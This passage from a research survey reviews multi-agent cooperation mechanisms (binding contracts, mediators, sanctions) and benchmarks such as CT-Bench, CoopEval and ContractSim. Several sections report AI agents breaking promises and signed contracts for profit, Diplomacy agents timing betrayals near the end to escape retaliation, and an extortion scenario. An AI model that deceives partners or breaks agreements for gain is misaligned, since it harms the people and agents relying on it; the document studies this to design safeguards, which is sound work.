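In the main comparisons, Zhu and colleagues averaged each method over 10 training runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect when there was no agreement. They also learned to reject plans in which only they would cooperate, so a partner that always proposes to defect can't exploit them. The decentralized version also reached mutual cooperation, though less steadily. Agents trained separately ended up defecting, as did those trained with MOCA, which wasn't given a hand-made form of contract here.

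The next test was a 16-step game on a row of cells, with an agent starting at each end. For every cell an agent has advanced toward the other's starting point, it gains 1 per step and the other loses 2. Each is tempted to advance, but together they do best by staying where they started, which gives each of them 0. Only the agents that could make commitments learned to stay.

Zhu and colleagues used the constraint in a public goods game with a factor of 1.5 and increased the number of agents, averaging over five runs. The last column is based on the assumption that the agents share the pot equally, as is usual.

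| Agents | Plans that all agents accepted | Total reward | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method scales well. The agreement rate does stay above 99%, but the share of the possible gain that the agents achieve falls from nearly 100% to 80% with five agents and 73% with ten.

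The likely explanation is that the agents agree to let some of them free-ride. With five agents, if four contribute, each of the four still gains 0.2 and the fifth gains 1.2. The contributors do better than they would without an agreement, so they accept. The total is then 2.0, very close to the result. With ten agents, seven contributors are enough for each to gain a little. With three agents, two contributors would only break even, so they have no reason to let the third free-ride. A designer could not detect this free-riding from the agreement rate alone.

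### Losing 1 now to gain 2 later

The most relevant test for agents that have to pay first is a game with these payoffs:

| | B yields | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| A takes | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Taking is better for each agent whatever the other does, so without an agreement both take and get 0. If only one yields, the pair gains 1 in total, but the agent that yields loses 1. No plan for a single step makes both better off, and an agent that judges each step separately will never agree to yield.

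Suppose instead that they agree on two steps at once, with A yielding in the first and B in the second. For A, which loses first, the pair of steps is worth

**−1 + 2γ**.

This is positive if γ is above 0.5. For B, it is worth 2 − γ, which is always positive. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhu and colleagues used, A gets 0.98 and B gets 1.01. If they keep alternating for all 16 steps of the game, A's total is about 7.3 and B's about 7.5.

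A is in the same position here as in the original exchange. If agreements covered only one step, B would collect its 2 and then refuse to commit to yielding. A could threaten never to yield again, but both know that the game ends after 16 steps, so by backward induction the threat is not credible. An agreement that covers both steps binds B before A has lost anything.

Zhu and colleagues extended their method so that agents could commit to several steps at once. The agents learned to take turns yielding, and they earned far more than those trained with the other methods. Because Zhu and colleagues extended only their own method, the comparison mainly shows the value of longer commitments and is weaker evidence that their way of learning is better than others.

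The same calculation works for longer delays. If an agent pays c now and receives b after k steps, a binding agreement is worth signing when γᵏb is more than c. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the delay can be up to 10 steps, which is slightly longer than grim trigger allows even when each agent sees the other's choices. The original exchange between A and B needs an agreement that covers the four steps from A's job to B's.

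Patience also affects who is willing to yield first. At γ = 0.99, A and B have little reason to argue about the order. At γ = 0.6, each pair of steps is worth 0.2 to the agent that yields first and 1.4 to the other, so both would rather yield second. They could avoid the argument by committing to a coin toss before they know the result, as in the joint lotteries of Kalai and colleagues. The toss would be worth 0.5 to each on average, even in a single step. Zhu and colleagues' agents can't do this because they see the proposed actions before they commit.

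In the earlier Cleanup example, an agent gives up 0.6 to remove a piece of waste, and its share of the two extra apples is worth only 0.33, so it wouldn't agree to be the only cleaner. Now suppose all five agents agree to remove one piece each, in five successive steps. The agent that goes first still gives up 0.6, but it gets a fifth of ten extra apples, worth about 1.60 at γ = 0.99. It comes out 1.00 ahead, so it has reason to sign the agreement.

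The objection therefore holds for agreements about a single step, but not for longer ones in which agents take turns. If the same agent always has to clean, for instance because nobody else can reach the river, the objection still holds and that agent would need payment.

Making agreements longer does not make them easier to write. Even with two actions, an agent has 65,536 possible plans for 16 steps. The game with yielding and taking is unusually easy to plan for because its payoffs never change. In Cleanup, the right move depends on where the waste appears and where the other agents are, so an agent bound to a fixed list of moves might clean a river that is already clean.

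### Handing the choice to a mediator

Hughes and colleagues foresaw this problem. For larger environments, they suggested a central agent whose policy the members of an alliance could choose to follow. The agents would then only have to decide whether to join.

Game theorists call such a third party a mediator, an idea that Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed. A mediator asks all the agents to let it act for them, and what it does for those who agree depends on which agents they are. The others choose their own actions. An agent can't agree and then act differently, because the mediator acts in its place.

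When A and B choose at the same moment, a suitable mediator acts for both if both join, and does not act for an agent that joins alone. This gives the same payoffs as the conditional promises discussed earlier. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that in every symmetric game, where all players are in the same position, some mediator makes it an equilibrium for everyone to join, and that this equilibrium achieves the highest possible social welfare.

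Their mediators follow fixed plans. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) instead train the mediator alongside the agents. The agents learn from their own rewards and have an extra action, joining the mediator. The mediator learns to maximize the total reward of the agents that have joined.

A mediator that maximizes only this total can discourage agents from joining. In a public goods game with three players and a factor of 2, it contributes for any two agents that have joined, and each of them gains 1/3. The third agent stays out because it then gets 4/3, whereas it would get only 1 by joining.

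Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints that have to hold on average:

- **Joining must pay.** An agent that joins gets at least as much as it would have gotten by staying out.
- **Staying out must not pay.** An agent that stays out gets no more than it would have gotten by joining.

The mediator estimates what each agent would have gotten if it had made the other choice. It gives an agent's constraint more weight when the constraint fails and less when the constraint is met by a margin.

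In the three-player game, the constrained mediator should contribute only 75% of the time when two agents have joined. An agent that stays out then gets 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator came close, contributing 77% of the time for two agents and almost always for three.

Ivanov and colleagues also tested larger groups, as well as a game of ten turns. Average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

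| Public goods game | No mediator | Mediator that only maximizes the total | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, 3 agents | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| One turn, 10 agents | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| One turn, 25 agents | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Ten turns, 3 agents, joining one turn at a time | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Ten turns, 3 agents, joining for the whole game | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

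In the ten-turn game, the length of the commitment mattered more than the constraints. Each agent starts with 1 and may each turn contribute half of what it has. If two agents have joined, the third ends a single turn with 1.67 by staying out and 1.50 by joining. But contributions compound, so over ten turns it ends with about 16 by staying out the whole time and about 58 by joining. An agent that has to decide once for the whole game therefore joins, even without constraints to encourage it.

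Ivanov and colleagues also tested a two-step game in which one agent loses before it benefits. Cooperation in the first step takes 1 from that agent and gives the other 4, while cooperation in the second gives both 2. The agent that loses first therefore gets −1 + 2γ from cooperating throughout, as before. When agents joined the mediator for one step at a time, this agent let the mediator act for it in the first step only 1% of the time, compared with 99% when joining covered both steps.

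A mediator could handle the original exchange in the same way, but B's commitment would have to last until step three. If B could leave after A had worked, the mediator would not help.

The constraints keep joining voluntary, but they don't make the result fair. In another test, one agent could sacrifice itself, which left it with a payoff of 0 and gave the other agent 5. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 2, and mutual defection gave each 1. A mediator that only maximized the total payoff chose the sacrifice, so the agent it sacrificed almost never joined. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40% of the time, and both agents joined. The sacrificed agent averaged about 1.2, slightly better than it would have done by defecting, while the other averaged about 3.2 and took most of the gain. A designer who wants a more even division has to build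 it into the mediator's goal.

The evidence for trained mediators comes from small games where the best outcome is obvious. Ivanov and colleagues didn't compare their method with others, but Zhu and colleagues tested it against other methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The mediator without constraints came second to Zhu and colleagues' own method, and the mediator with constraints never settled on either cooperation or defection. They suggest that its constantly changing weights may be the cause. The mediator without constraints should be enough in a two-player game like this one, since no third agent can free-ride on the pair.

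Training a mediator also requires access to all the agents' observations and rewards, which separate owners may not want to share. The constraints consider only one agent staying out at a time, so a group might still do better by staying out together. Monderer and Tennenholtz focused on mediators that prevent this, but Ivanov and colleagues leave it to future work because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of agents.

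### When agents can break their agreements

In all these experiments except the looser version of Gifting, the environment or the mediator carries out the agents' agreements. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens with and without such enforcement. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate before every turn, then all move at once, and the rules don't require them to keep their word.

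Kramár and colleagues gave agents that already played well without talking two ways to make agreements about the next turn. Two agents could agree not to attack each other, or agree on the exact moves of all their units. When choosing exact moves, the agents simulated what might happen under different contracts. They favored contracts with a high product of the two sides' gains, which rules out very lopsided deals. For example, gains of 6 and 6 have a product of 36, while gains of 10 and 1 have a product of 10.

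Agents that negotiated enforced agreements about exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. Peace agreements helped less, raising the negotiators' win rate by up to 56%.

The researchers then stopped enforcing the agreements. They introduced agents that signed contracts, assumed that their partners would comply, and chose whatever move was best for themselves. These agents won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators.

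Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses against agents that break agreements. Some agents refused to deal with a player for the rest of the game once it had broken an agreement, which greatly reduced the advantage of cheating. Others also imposed sanctions, giving as much weight to lowering the cheater's chance of winning as to raising their own. When these sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won more often than agents that cheated whenever it helped.

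A cheat can respond by choosing its moment. The researchers designed an agent that stayed honest until it had enough to gain from a breach and the others were too weak to retaliate. They then tuned both thresholds to win as often as possible against six agents that imposed sanctions. The results depended little on the kind of agreement:

| | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
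| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in win rate over the other agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions therefore removed nearly all of the advantage of cheating. But the agent still cheated near the end, when the others had little time or strength left to respond. A record of keeping 99.8% of agreements is weak evidence of what an agent will do when a breach could win it the game. A deposit or an enforced agreement is most useful then, as it is for B at step three.

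Agents also lose something when they impose sanctions. Kramár and colleagues built the willingness to punish into their agents and didn't let them unlearn it. They found that a population of such agents is only close to an equilibrium, because its members can gain slightly by cheating occasionally or by leaving the punishment to others. If agents will keep learning after deployment, a designer who relies on sanctions should make the willingness to punish a fixed part of each agent's program.

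## Language-model agents that write their own contracts

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what an agreement could contain, and the agents chose the size of a payment or picked actions from a fixed list. Language models can draft the terms themselves, in ordinary words or in code, so nobody has to predict which promises the agents will need.

Someone then has to interpret what they wrote. If B promises to "help with the harvest" and turns up for an hour, someone must decide whether that counts as helping before B's deposit can be taken. The agents can avoid some of these disputes by translating their agreement into conditions that a program can check, and both can inspect the translation before they sign. Or they can leave the agreement in words and have a judge, usually another language model, apply it to each case. A judge can deal with situations that nobody foresaw, but the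 agents can't be sure how it will rule.

In an early attempt, *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) put several copies of Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, into social dilemmas. They added a way to negotiate contracts and judge whether the agents had kept them. In one published negotiation, an agent agreed to transfer 11 emeralds to its partner at the end, which would leave it with 37 and its partner with 41. It accepted the smaller share because its partner had the extra work of mining diamonds. The experiments were preliminary, but they suggested that the reward contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues could also help language models.

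### Promising to pay for a later move

Wyse and colleagues built a larger test, CT-Bench, around the problem of paying first. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a 4×4 board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Entering a square costs one chip of that square's color. The start and finish squares are green, seven of the others are red, and seven are blue. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue with 14 blue and 2 green.

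A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and 0 if it doesn't. The quickest route takes six moves, so a player that pays for all of them keeps 10 chips and scores 70. The pair can score at most 140 together.

The 80 boards are of three kinds:

- On 20 **independent** boards, each player can reach the goal with its own chips.
- On 20 **mutually dependent** boards, neither can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
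- On 40 **asymmetric** boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

In the main version of the game, players can only promise to pay for a certain number of each other's later moves, not hand chips over. When Red steps onto a blue square that Blue has promised to cover, Blue decides whether to pay. Refusing saves Blue 5 points, but if Red has no other way to the goal, Red loses its entire score, usually around 70 points.

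A player that still needs help risks retaliation if it breaks a promise, so the temptation is greatest once it needs nothing more. On some boards, both squares next to the goal are blue, so Red can't finish without Blue, even if Blue no longer needs Red. Blue is then in the same position as B at step three. Without a contract, players that controlled these last squares broke their promises 30% of the time.

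The prompts told the models to be selfish and to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit them. They also gave each player a route that was good for both sides, so the test depends less on finding a path. Wyse and colleagues report that, without a contract, the models broke an average of 32% of their promises across all boards. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

### Three ways to write the contract

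Before the first move, the players could negotiate a contract for up to eight turns. Another language model, Qwen-3-235B, acted as judge. Each game used one of three kinds of contract:

- **Coded trading contract.** The players agree on who will pay for which squares. The judge condenses this into a short piece of structured data, which takes effect only if both players accept it. One entry might state that when Red enters row 2, column 1, Blue pays a blue chip. The program then makes the payment automatically, and a player that has run out of the promised chips scores 0.
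- **Natural-language trading contract.** The players negotiate in the same way, but nobody condenses the result. A term might be Red's written offer to give Blue a red chip at row 2, column 0. At every turn, the judge rereads the whole negotiation and decides whether it covers the proposed move. If it does, the program makes the payment.
- **Coded points contract.** Each player agrees to give the other between 0 and 20 points if it reaches the goal. In one game, Blue agreed to give Red 18 points for finishing, and Red agreed to give Blue nothing. The program transfers the points at the end, but the players still choose whether to pay for each other's moves.

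A trading contract prevents agents from breaking a promise, while a points contract rewards them for keeping it. In the game with the 18-point deal, Blue needed one red chip. Red gave up 5 points to cover that move and earned 18 in return. If both took the quickest route, Red would end with 83 points and Blue with 57, compared with 70 and 0 if Red finished alone.

### What the contracts changed

Coded trading contracts raised the average joint reward from 0.77 of the maximum to 0.89. Points contracts had almost no effect, at 0.78, and natural-language contracts lowered it slightly, to 0.75. The results differed a lot by model:

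| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Joint reward, no contract | Joint reward, coded trading | Joint reward, natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

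Nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. For the other three, coded contracts changed the joint reward by no more than 0.02.

Llama Maverick did best without a contract, but this may not be a strength. In a version of the game with immediate swaps, both Llama models made far more trades that brought them no benefit than the other models did, despite being told to be selfish. Such trades raise the joint reward, but an owner who gave such an agent access to a bank account could lose money.

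The coded trading contracts worked by replacing promises. Players with a contract made 38% fewer promises, and they still broke 29% of those they made. So the models were about as unreliable as before, but less depended on their promises.

The weak effect of points contracts is more surprising. A payment of more than 5 points for the partner's success should be enough to make a selfish player cover the last chip its partner needs. Yet the share of broken promises at the squares next to the goal fell only from 30% to 21%, and Qwen-3-30B still broke 86% of its promises overall. This may be partly because some of these contracts paid only one of the players. A model also has to work out that the payment makes it worth keeping its promise, which isn't necessary when the contract carries out the promise automatically.

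Wyse and colleagues also ran the whole test with immediate swaps of chips instead of promises, which gives some idea of how much the delay matters:

| Contract | Joint reward with promises to pay later | Joint reward with immediate swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Coded points | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Coded trading | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Natural-language trading | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The coded trading contract added 0.12 when players had to rely on promises, but only 0.03 when they could swap chips on the spot. This would be expected if the contract mainly serves to guarantee that players keep their promises later. But the two versions also differ in that a player can keep a swapped chip and score 5 points for it, while a promise can only be used for a move.

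Most of these numbers come from a single game per board, with each model playing a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 played every board five times. The contracts ranked in the same order across its runs, but the share of natural-language games in which both players finished shifted by 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 or less for the coded contracts. The natural-language figures for the other models are therefore the least certain.

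### Why words did worse than code

The difference was largest on the mutually dependent boards. Both players reached the goal 79% of the time with a coded trading contract, 61% without a contract, and only 46% with a natural-language contract.

The terms of the two kinds of trading contract were about equally good, with players using about 2.6 covered squares per game under each. But the players needed four, two each, so they still had to make some promises during the game. With a coded contract, they proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with a natural-language contract.

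The models' written reasoning suggests why. When models with a natural-language contract decided against a further arrangement, 94% of the time they cited the existing contract, which they assumed covered everything. The figure for coded contracts was 74%. Gaps are probably easier to see in a short list of squares than in a long conversation.

A natural-language contract could even undermine cooperation that already worked. On these boards, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 without a contract scored 70 each, the best possible result for an equal pair. With a natural-language contract, they averaged 39.

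Mistakes by the judge don't seem to be the cause, although the evidence is incomplete. The judge approved 1,155 moves under natural-language contracts and was wrong about only three, each time confusing a square with one nearby. But this check didn't include the moves that the judge rejected. If it wrongly rejected one covered move in ten, a player relying on two such moves would have at least one rejected in 19% of games. A designer who uses a language model as judge needs to measure both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, as with the checks that decide whether B loses its deposit.

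The agents can also write bad terms. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red offered a red chip for a blue square, where it would have been useless. Blue caught the mistake but also claimed that it could finish without help, which was impossible on a mutually dependent board. Red accepted the claim anyway.

In a game like this, a program could check before the players sign whether the agreed squares give each of them a complete route, and list any missing squares. This would address the false confidence that Wyse and colleagues found. For most real contracts it is harder to check whether the terms are sufficient, but agents could at least be required to state what they will still need once everyone has kept their side of the contract.

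### When one player needs the other more

On the asymmetric boards, coded trading contracts mainly helped Blue, the weaker player. Blue's average score was 68% higher than without a contract, while Red's didn't change significantly.

One reason is that Red often agreed to an even exchange. In 49% of the coded trading contracts on these boards, each player covered the same number of squares. If Red covers one of Blue's moves and Blue covers one of Red's, Red still spends six chips and scores 70, the same as it would have alone, so Blue gets the whole gain.

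Red could ask for more. If Blue covered two of Red's moves in return for one, Red would end with 75 and Blue with 65. But Red would have to change its route to include blue squares, where Blue could cover its moves, and work out the contract and the new route together. The models rarely managed this. On asymmetric boards, they got both players above what they could have scored alone 6% to 10% of the time with contracts, depending on the type of contract, and never without one.

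The terms of points contracts are easier to work out because Red can keep its route and ask for points. These contracts were also much more lopsided. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player was due to receive anything, and for the Qwen models the figure was 74%.

Red also bargained better when it knew how much Blue needed Red. Wyse and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 by hiding each player's position, chips and best route from the other during the negotiation. Red secured a net 12.9 points when it could see Blue's situation and 5.1 when it couldn't, which barely covers the value of one chip. An agent that must go first and depends on its partner therefore has a reason to keep its situation private, even though sharing it would make a working contract easier to write.

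### Playing against a different model

Agents with different owners will often run on different models. On the mutually dependent boards, Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with the unreliable Qwen-3-30B and the reliable Claude Haiku 4.5. The average scores, with the first mover's score first, were:

| First mover | Second mover | No contract | Coded trading contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
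| Qwen-3-30B | GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |

When Qwen-3-30B moved first, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves, then stopped cooperating once it reached the goal. It kept 6 of its 102 promises. When it moved second, it turned down exchanges that both players needed. The coded contract fixed both problems and left Qwen-3-30B with more points than it had earned by cheating.

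Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1 broke 28 of its 109. This gave GPT-4.1 a lead of 7 to 9 points. The contract removed the lead but also lowered the pair's total by 10 to 14 points. If both agents mostly keep their promises, a designer might do better without a contract, or with one that covers only the final moves, when agents have the most to gain from cheating.

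### Contracts compared with other mechanisms

CT-Bench compares contracts with each other. Tewolde and colleagues used their benchmark, CoopEval, to compare contracts with three other mechanisms: repetition, reputation and mediators. They tested four models, plus Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, for a total of six players. Each played all the others.

The four dilemmas included the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public goods game. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. Each player wants to name a number just below the other's, so both end up naming 2 instead of 5. The fourth was a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest more money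 while the other decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns.

The contracts in CoopEval are simpler than those in CT-Bench. An agent proposes one number for each action, which is what a player receives from the others, or pays them, for taking that action. The agents use this procedure:

1. Every agent proposes a contract.
2. Every agent votes for all the proposals it approves of. The one with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.
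3. Every agent decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all of them do.
4. The agents play the game.

The vote prevents agents from signing different contracts when any one of them would have worked equally well. The matching plans of Kalai and colleagues can fail in the same way.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma they used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the winning contract transfers 2 to any player that cooperates from the other player. A player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

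Mediators go through the same kind of vote. Each proposal specifies what the mediator will do depending on how many players have delegated their choice to it. With repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds. With reputation, players change partners every round and see the new partner's record of past rounds. In one of two versions, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

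The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. In the last column, models that score above average become more common and the others become rarer, as if users kept switching to whichever did best.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection for better-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
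| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, selection makes outcomes worse because it removes the models that sometimes cooperate, whereas with a mechanism it removes the models that can't use it. No model changes its behavior during selection, so the last column shows what happens when users drop the weaker models, not what the models would learn. The column also doesn't include any agents built to exploit the mechanism.

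### Why mechanisms that are equal in theory differed

The mechanisms Tewolde and colleagues compared can all support cooperation in equilibrium, but they differ in how much each agent must work out when it acts.

A contract needs only one good proposal for the whole group, and the agents almost always signed the winning one. If a contract makes cooperating the best action whatever the others do, an agent doesn't have to guess what they will do. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts did this, as did 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder because its two players face different payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a contract that worked 83% of the time, and the other models did so only 50% to 67% of the time.

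Mediators should be almost as easy to use as contracts, and the models often proposed good ones. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B frequently failed to let the mediator choose for them, even when it had won the vote. This failure explains most of the gap between mediators and contracts, and the gap disappears once selection has made those two models rare.

With reputation, an agent has to judge a stranger from a record and trust that others will judge it the same way. The models' reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players 58% of the time, far more often than under the other mechanisms. The models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet, which defeats the purpose of a good reputation. Showing them more of the history made the result worse, and so did making further rounds more likely, although that should give a player more reason to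 protect its reputation.

The averages also don't show how the gain was divided. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have earned from mutual cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. A player can exceed 100% only at another player's expense. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts when its partners defected.

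CoopEval doesn't test what happens when costs come before benefits. The players choose at the same time and receive each round's points immediately, so nobody has to keep a promise after collecting the benefit. The good result for repetition might not hold if benefits were delayed. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs 1 point and gives the partner 2. With a 0.8 chance of another round, and assuming undelivered points are lost when the game ends, grim trigger could sustain cooperation with a delay of up to two rounds if players saw each other's choices, but only one round if they saw just the points. A contract that pays players as soon as they cooperate would keep the right incentive at any delay, though a long delay would give them less reason to sign.

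### Newer models

Both benchmarks used models that newer ones have overtaken, but some evidence suggests that newer models still need a mechanism. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Eight of them, including GPT 5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, defected essentially every time, and GPT-4o was again the exception.

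The researchers then told each model how similar its partner was, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. When a partner is likely to make the same choice, an agent may reason that if it cooperates, the partner probably will too. GPT 5.4 mini treated its partner's choice as independent of its own and defected at every level of similarity.

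When Kundu and colleagues based the similarity scores on how the models had answered other test questions, or had the models rate each other, the agents achieved between 2% and 80% of the gain from cooperation. The best versions matched the published result for contracts, although the models differed. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when the score supposedly came from random coin tosses. A contract is safer because a similarity score leaves the payoffs unchanged, so an agent can still defect and exploit a partner that believes the score.

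### Contracts without enforcement

The boards in CT-Bench never change, so the players can name every payment in advance. Wyse and colleagues warn that coded contracts may work less well where agents can't foresee everything. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested language models in such a setting, with no one to enforce the contracts.

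In the ContractSim test, a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language. The customer then pays and the supplier produces in alternating weeks. Prices change, food spoils and some deliveries go missing. The supplier knows more about these risks than the customer does.

When there was little uncertainty, the models usually agreed on contracts that were possible to fulfill and good for both sides. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings did so, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The models included clauses for what should happen if something went wrong only when the prompt asked for them.

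The agents then broke many of the contracts they had signed. Depending on the test, they cheated a cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of episodes. Making the contract easier to fulfill didn't stop them, so they seem to have cheated for profit rather than because they couldn't deliver. Instructions not to cheat, or institutional incentives to comply, reduced the cheating rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less.

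Enforcement alone wouldn't fix missing clauses, since a program would also enforce a contract that no longer makes sense. Suppose B's job normally costs it 4 but occasionally costs 12, and is worth 10 to A. A contract that forces B to work regardless makes the pair lose 2 whenever the cost is high. A clause that excuses B in those cases requires somebody to verify the cost, which B has a reason to exaggerate.

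A and B could instead agree that B will either do the job or pay A 10. A is equally well off in both cases, and B will choose to work whenever the job costs less than 10. Nobody has to verify the cost or predict what might raise it. The judge only needs to know whether B did the job. However, B has to put the 10 in escrow before A works, or it could refuse both to work and to pay.

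## Testing a mechanism for failure, extortion and collusion

Agents may cooperate at the end of training because of the mechanism or because of something else in the setup. Even if the mechanism is responsible, it may benefit one agent at the other's expense, or both at someone else's expense.

### Six tests

The first test is to remove the penalty for breaking an agreement while still letting the agents propose and accept agreements. The agents then need further training, because frozen agents would behave as before. If B still works at step three, enforcement wasn't the reason. The agents may instead explore too little to discover that defecting would earn them more reward, or their training reward may include part of their partner's reward.

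*Coopetition-Gym v1* makes it easy to check for shared rewards because its 20 environments keep the game's payoffs separate from the reward used in training. A user can train each agent on its own payoff, on a mixture that includes its partners' payoffs, or on a fully cooperative reward. A claim about selfish agents should hold when each agent learns only from its own payoff.

Next, the designer can lengthen the delay between cost and benefit and see where cooperation stops. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the longest delay that agents tolerate suggests what was holding cooperation together:

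| Longest delay with cooperation | Likely support |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | Win-stay, lose-shift, with visible choices |
| 4 steps | Grim trigger, when partners notice only missing benefits |
| 9 steps | Grim trigger, with visible choices |
| 10 steps | A binding agreement, or a payment for the work itself |
| 11 steps or more | Something other than the agents' own discounted reward |

At 11 steps, cooperating is no longer worthwhile, so agents that still cooperate are making a mistake or have the wrong goal. If a binding agreement fails after only two or three steps, the agents are probably having trouble with credit assignment.

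The third test pairs the agents with defectors and with partners they haven't trained with. Sun and colleagues point out that agents trained together can settle on arbitrary conventions that nobody else understands, and then fail with new partners. This check needs no extra training if the designer has already repeated the experiment. Ten runs with two agents each give 90 pairs that haven't trained together. A better way to test the agents against defectors is to train a new partner to earn as much as it can against the frozen agent, including by turning down good offers to get better ones. A partner that always proposes to defect is a weak test, because the agent only has to say no.

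The designer should then keep training after cooperation appears, with all the agents still learning. Sun and colleagues note that agents can learn to influence what their partners learn, which a test with partners that no longer learn would miss. The test needs many runs. If the designer does five runs and cooperation lasts in all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With ten runs and no failures, the limit is 26%, and bringing it below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure.

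The fifth test is to report each agent's gain beside the total, because the total doesn't show whether the proposer keeps nearly everything. The right baseline for these gains is what each agent would get if the mechanism didn't exist. Suppose B can commit to wrecking A's crop unless A pays it 7. A would lose 8 if the crop were wrecked, so it pays. Paying leaves A 1 better off than refusing, but 7 worse off than if B couldn't make the commitment.

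Finally, the designer should count refused agreements, breaches and wrongful enforcements. Many refusals suggest bad terms or agents that haven't learned to judge them. Many breaches suggest that the penalty is too small. Wrongful enforcement points to a bad check, or to a judge that misreads agreements written in ordinary language.

The counts have to be made under the full voting rule, which requires every responder to accept a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues used a looser rule in the second phase of MOCA, their method for training agents to use reward contracts. They let two randomly chosen responders decide whether a contract took effect, which made it easier to explore different contracts. If each of seven responders independently accepts a contract 90% of the time, two chosen responders both accept it 81% of the time, but all seven accept it 48% of the time.

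The agreement about A's crop would pass this last test, since A never refuses and B never breaks its word. The extortion shows up only in the comparison with the right baseline.

### Why MOCA worked in one paper and failed in another

Christoffersen and colleagues report that agents trained with MOCA cooperated fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in groups of two, four and eight. Zhu and colleagues ran the MOCA team's released code as a baseline for their own method, and its two agents settled on defection after a few training iterations.

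The payoffs don't explain the difference. In the original two-agent experiment, each agent got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, and a lone defector got 3 while its partner got 0. Zhu and colleagues used −1, −2, 0 and −3, which are the same numbers with 3 subtracted from each.

Other parts of the setup did change:

| | Christoffersen and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A defector pays the other agent between 0 and 2 | A learnable transfer, with no hand-made rules |
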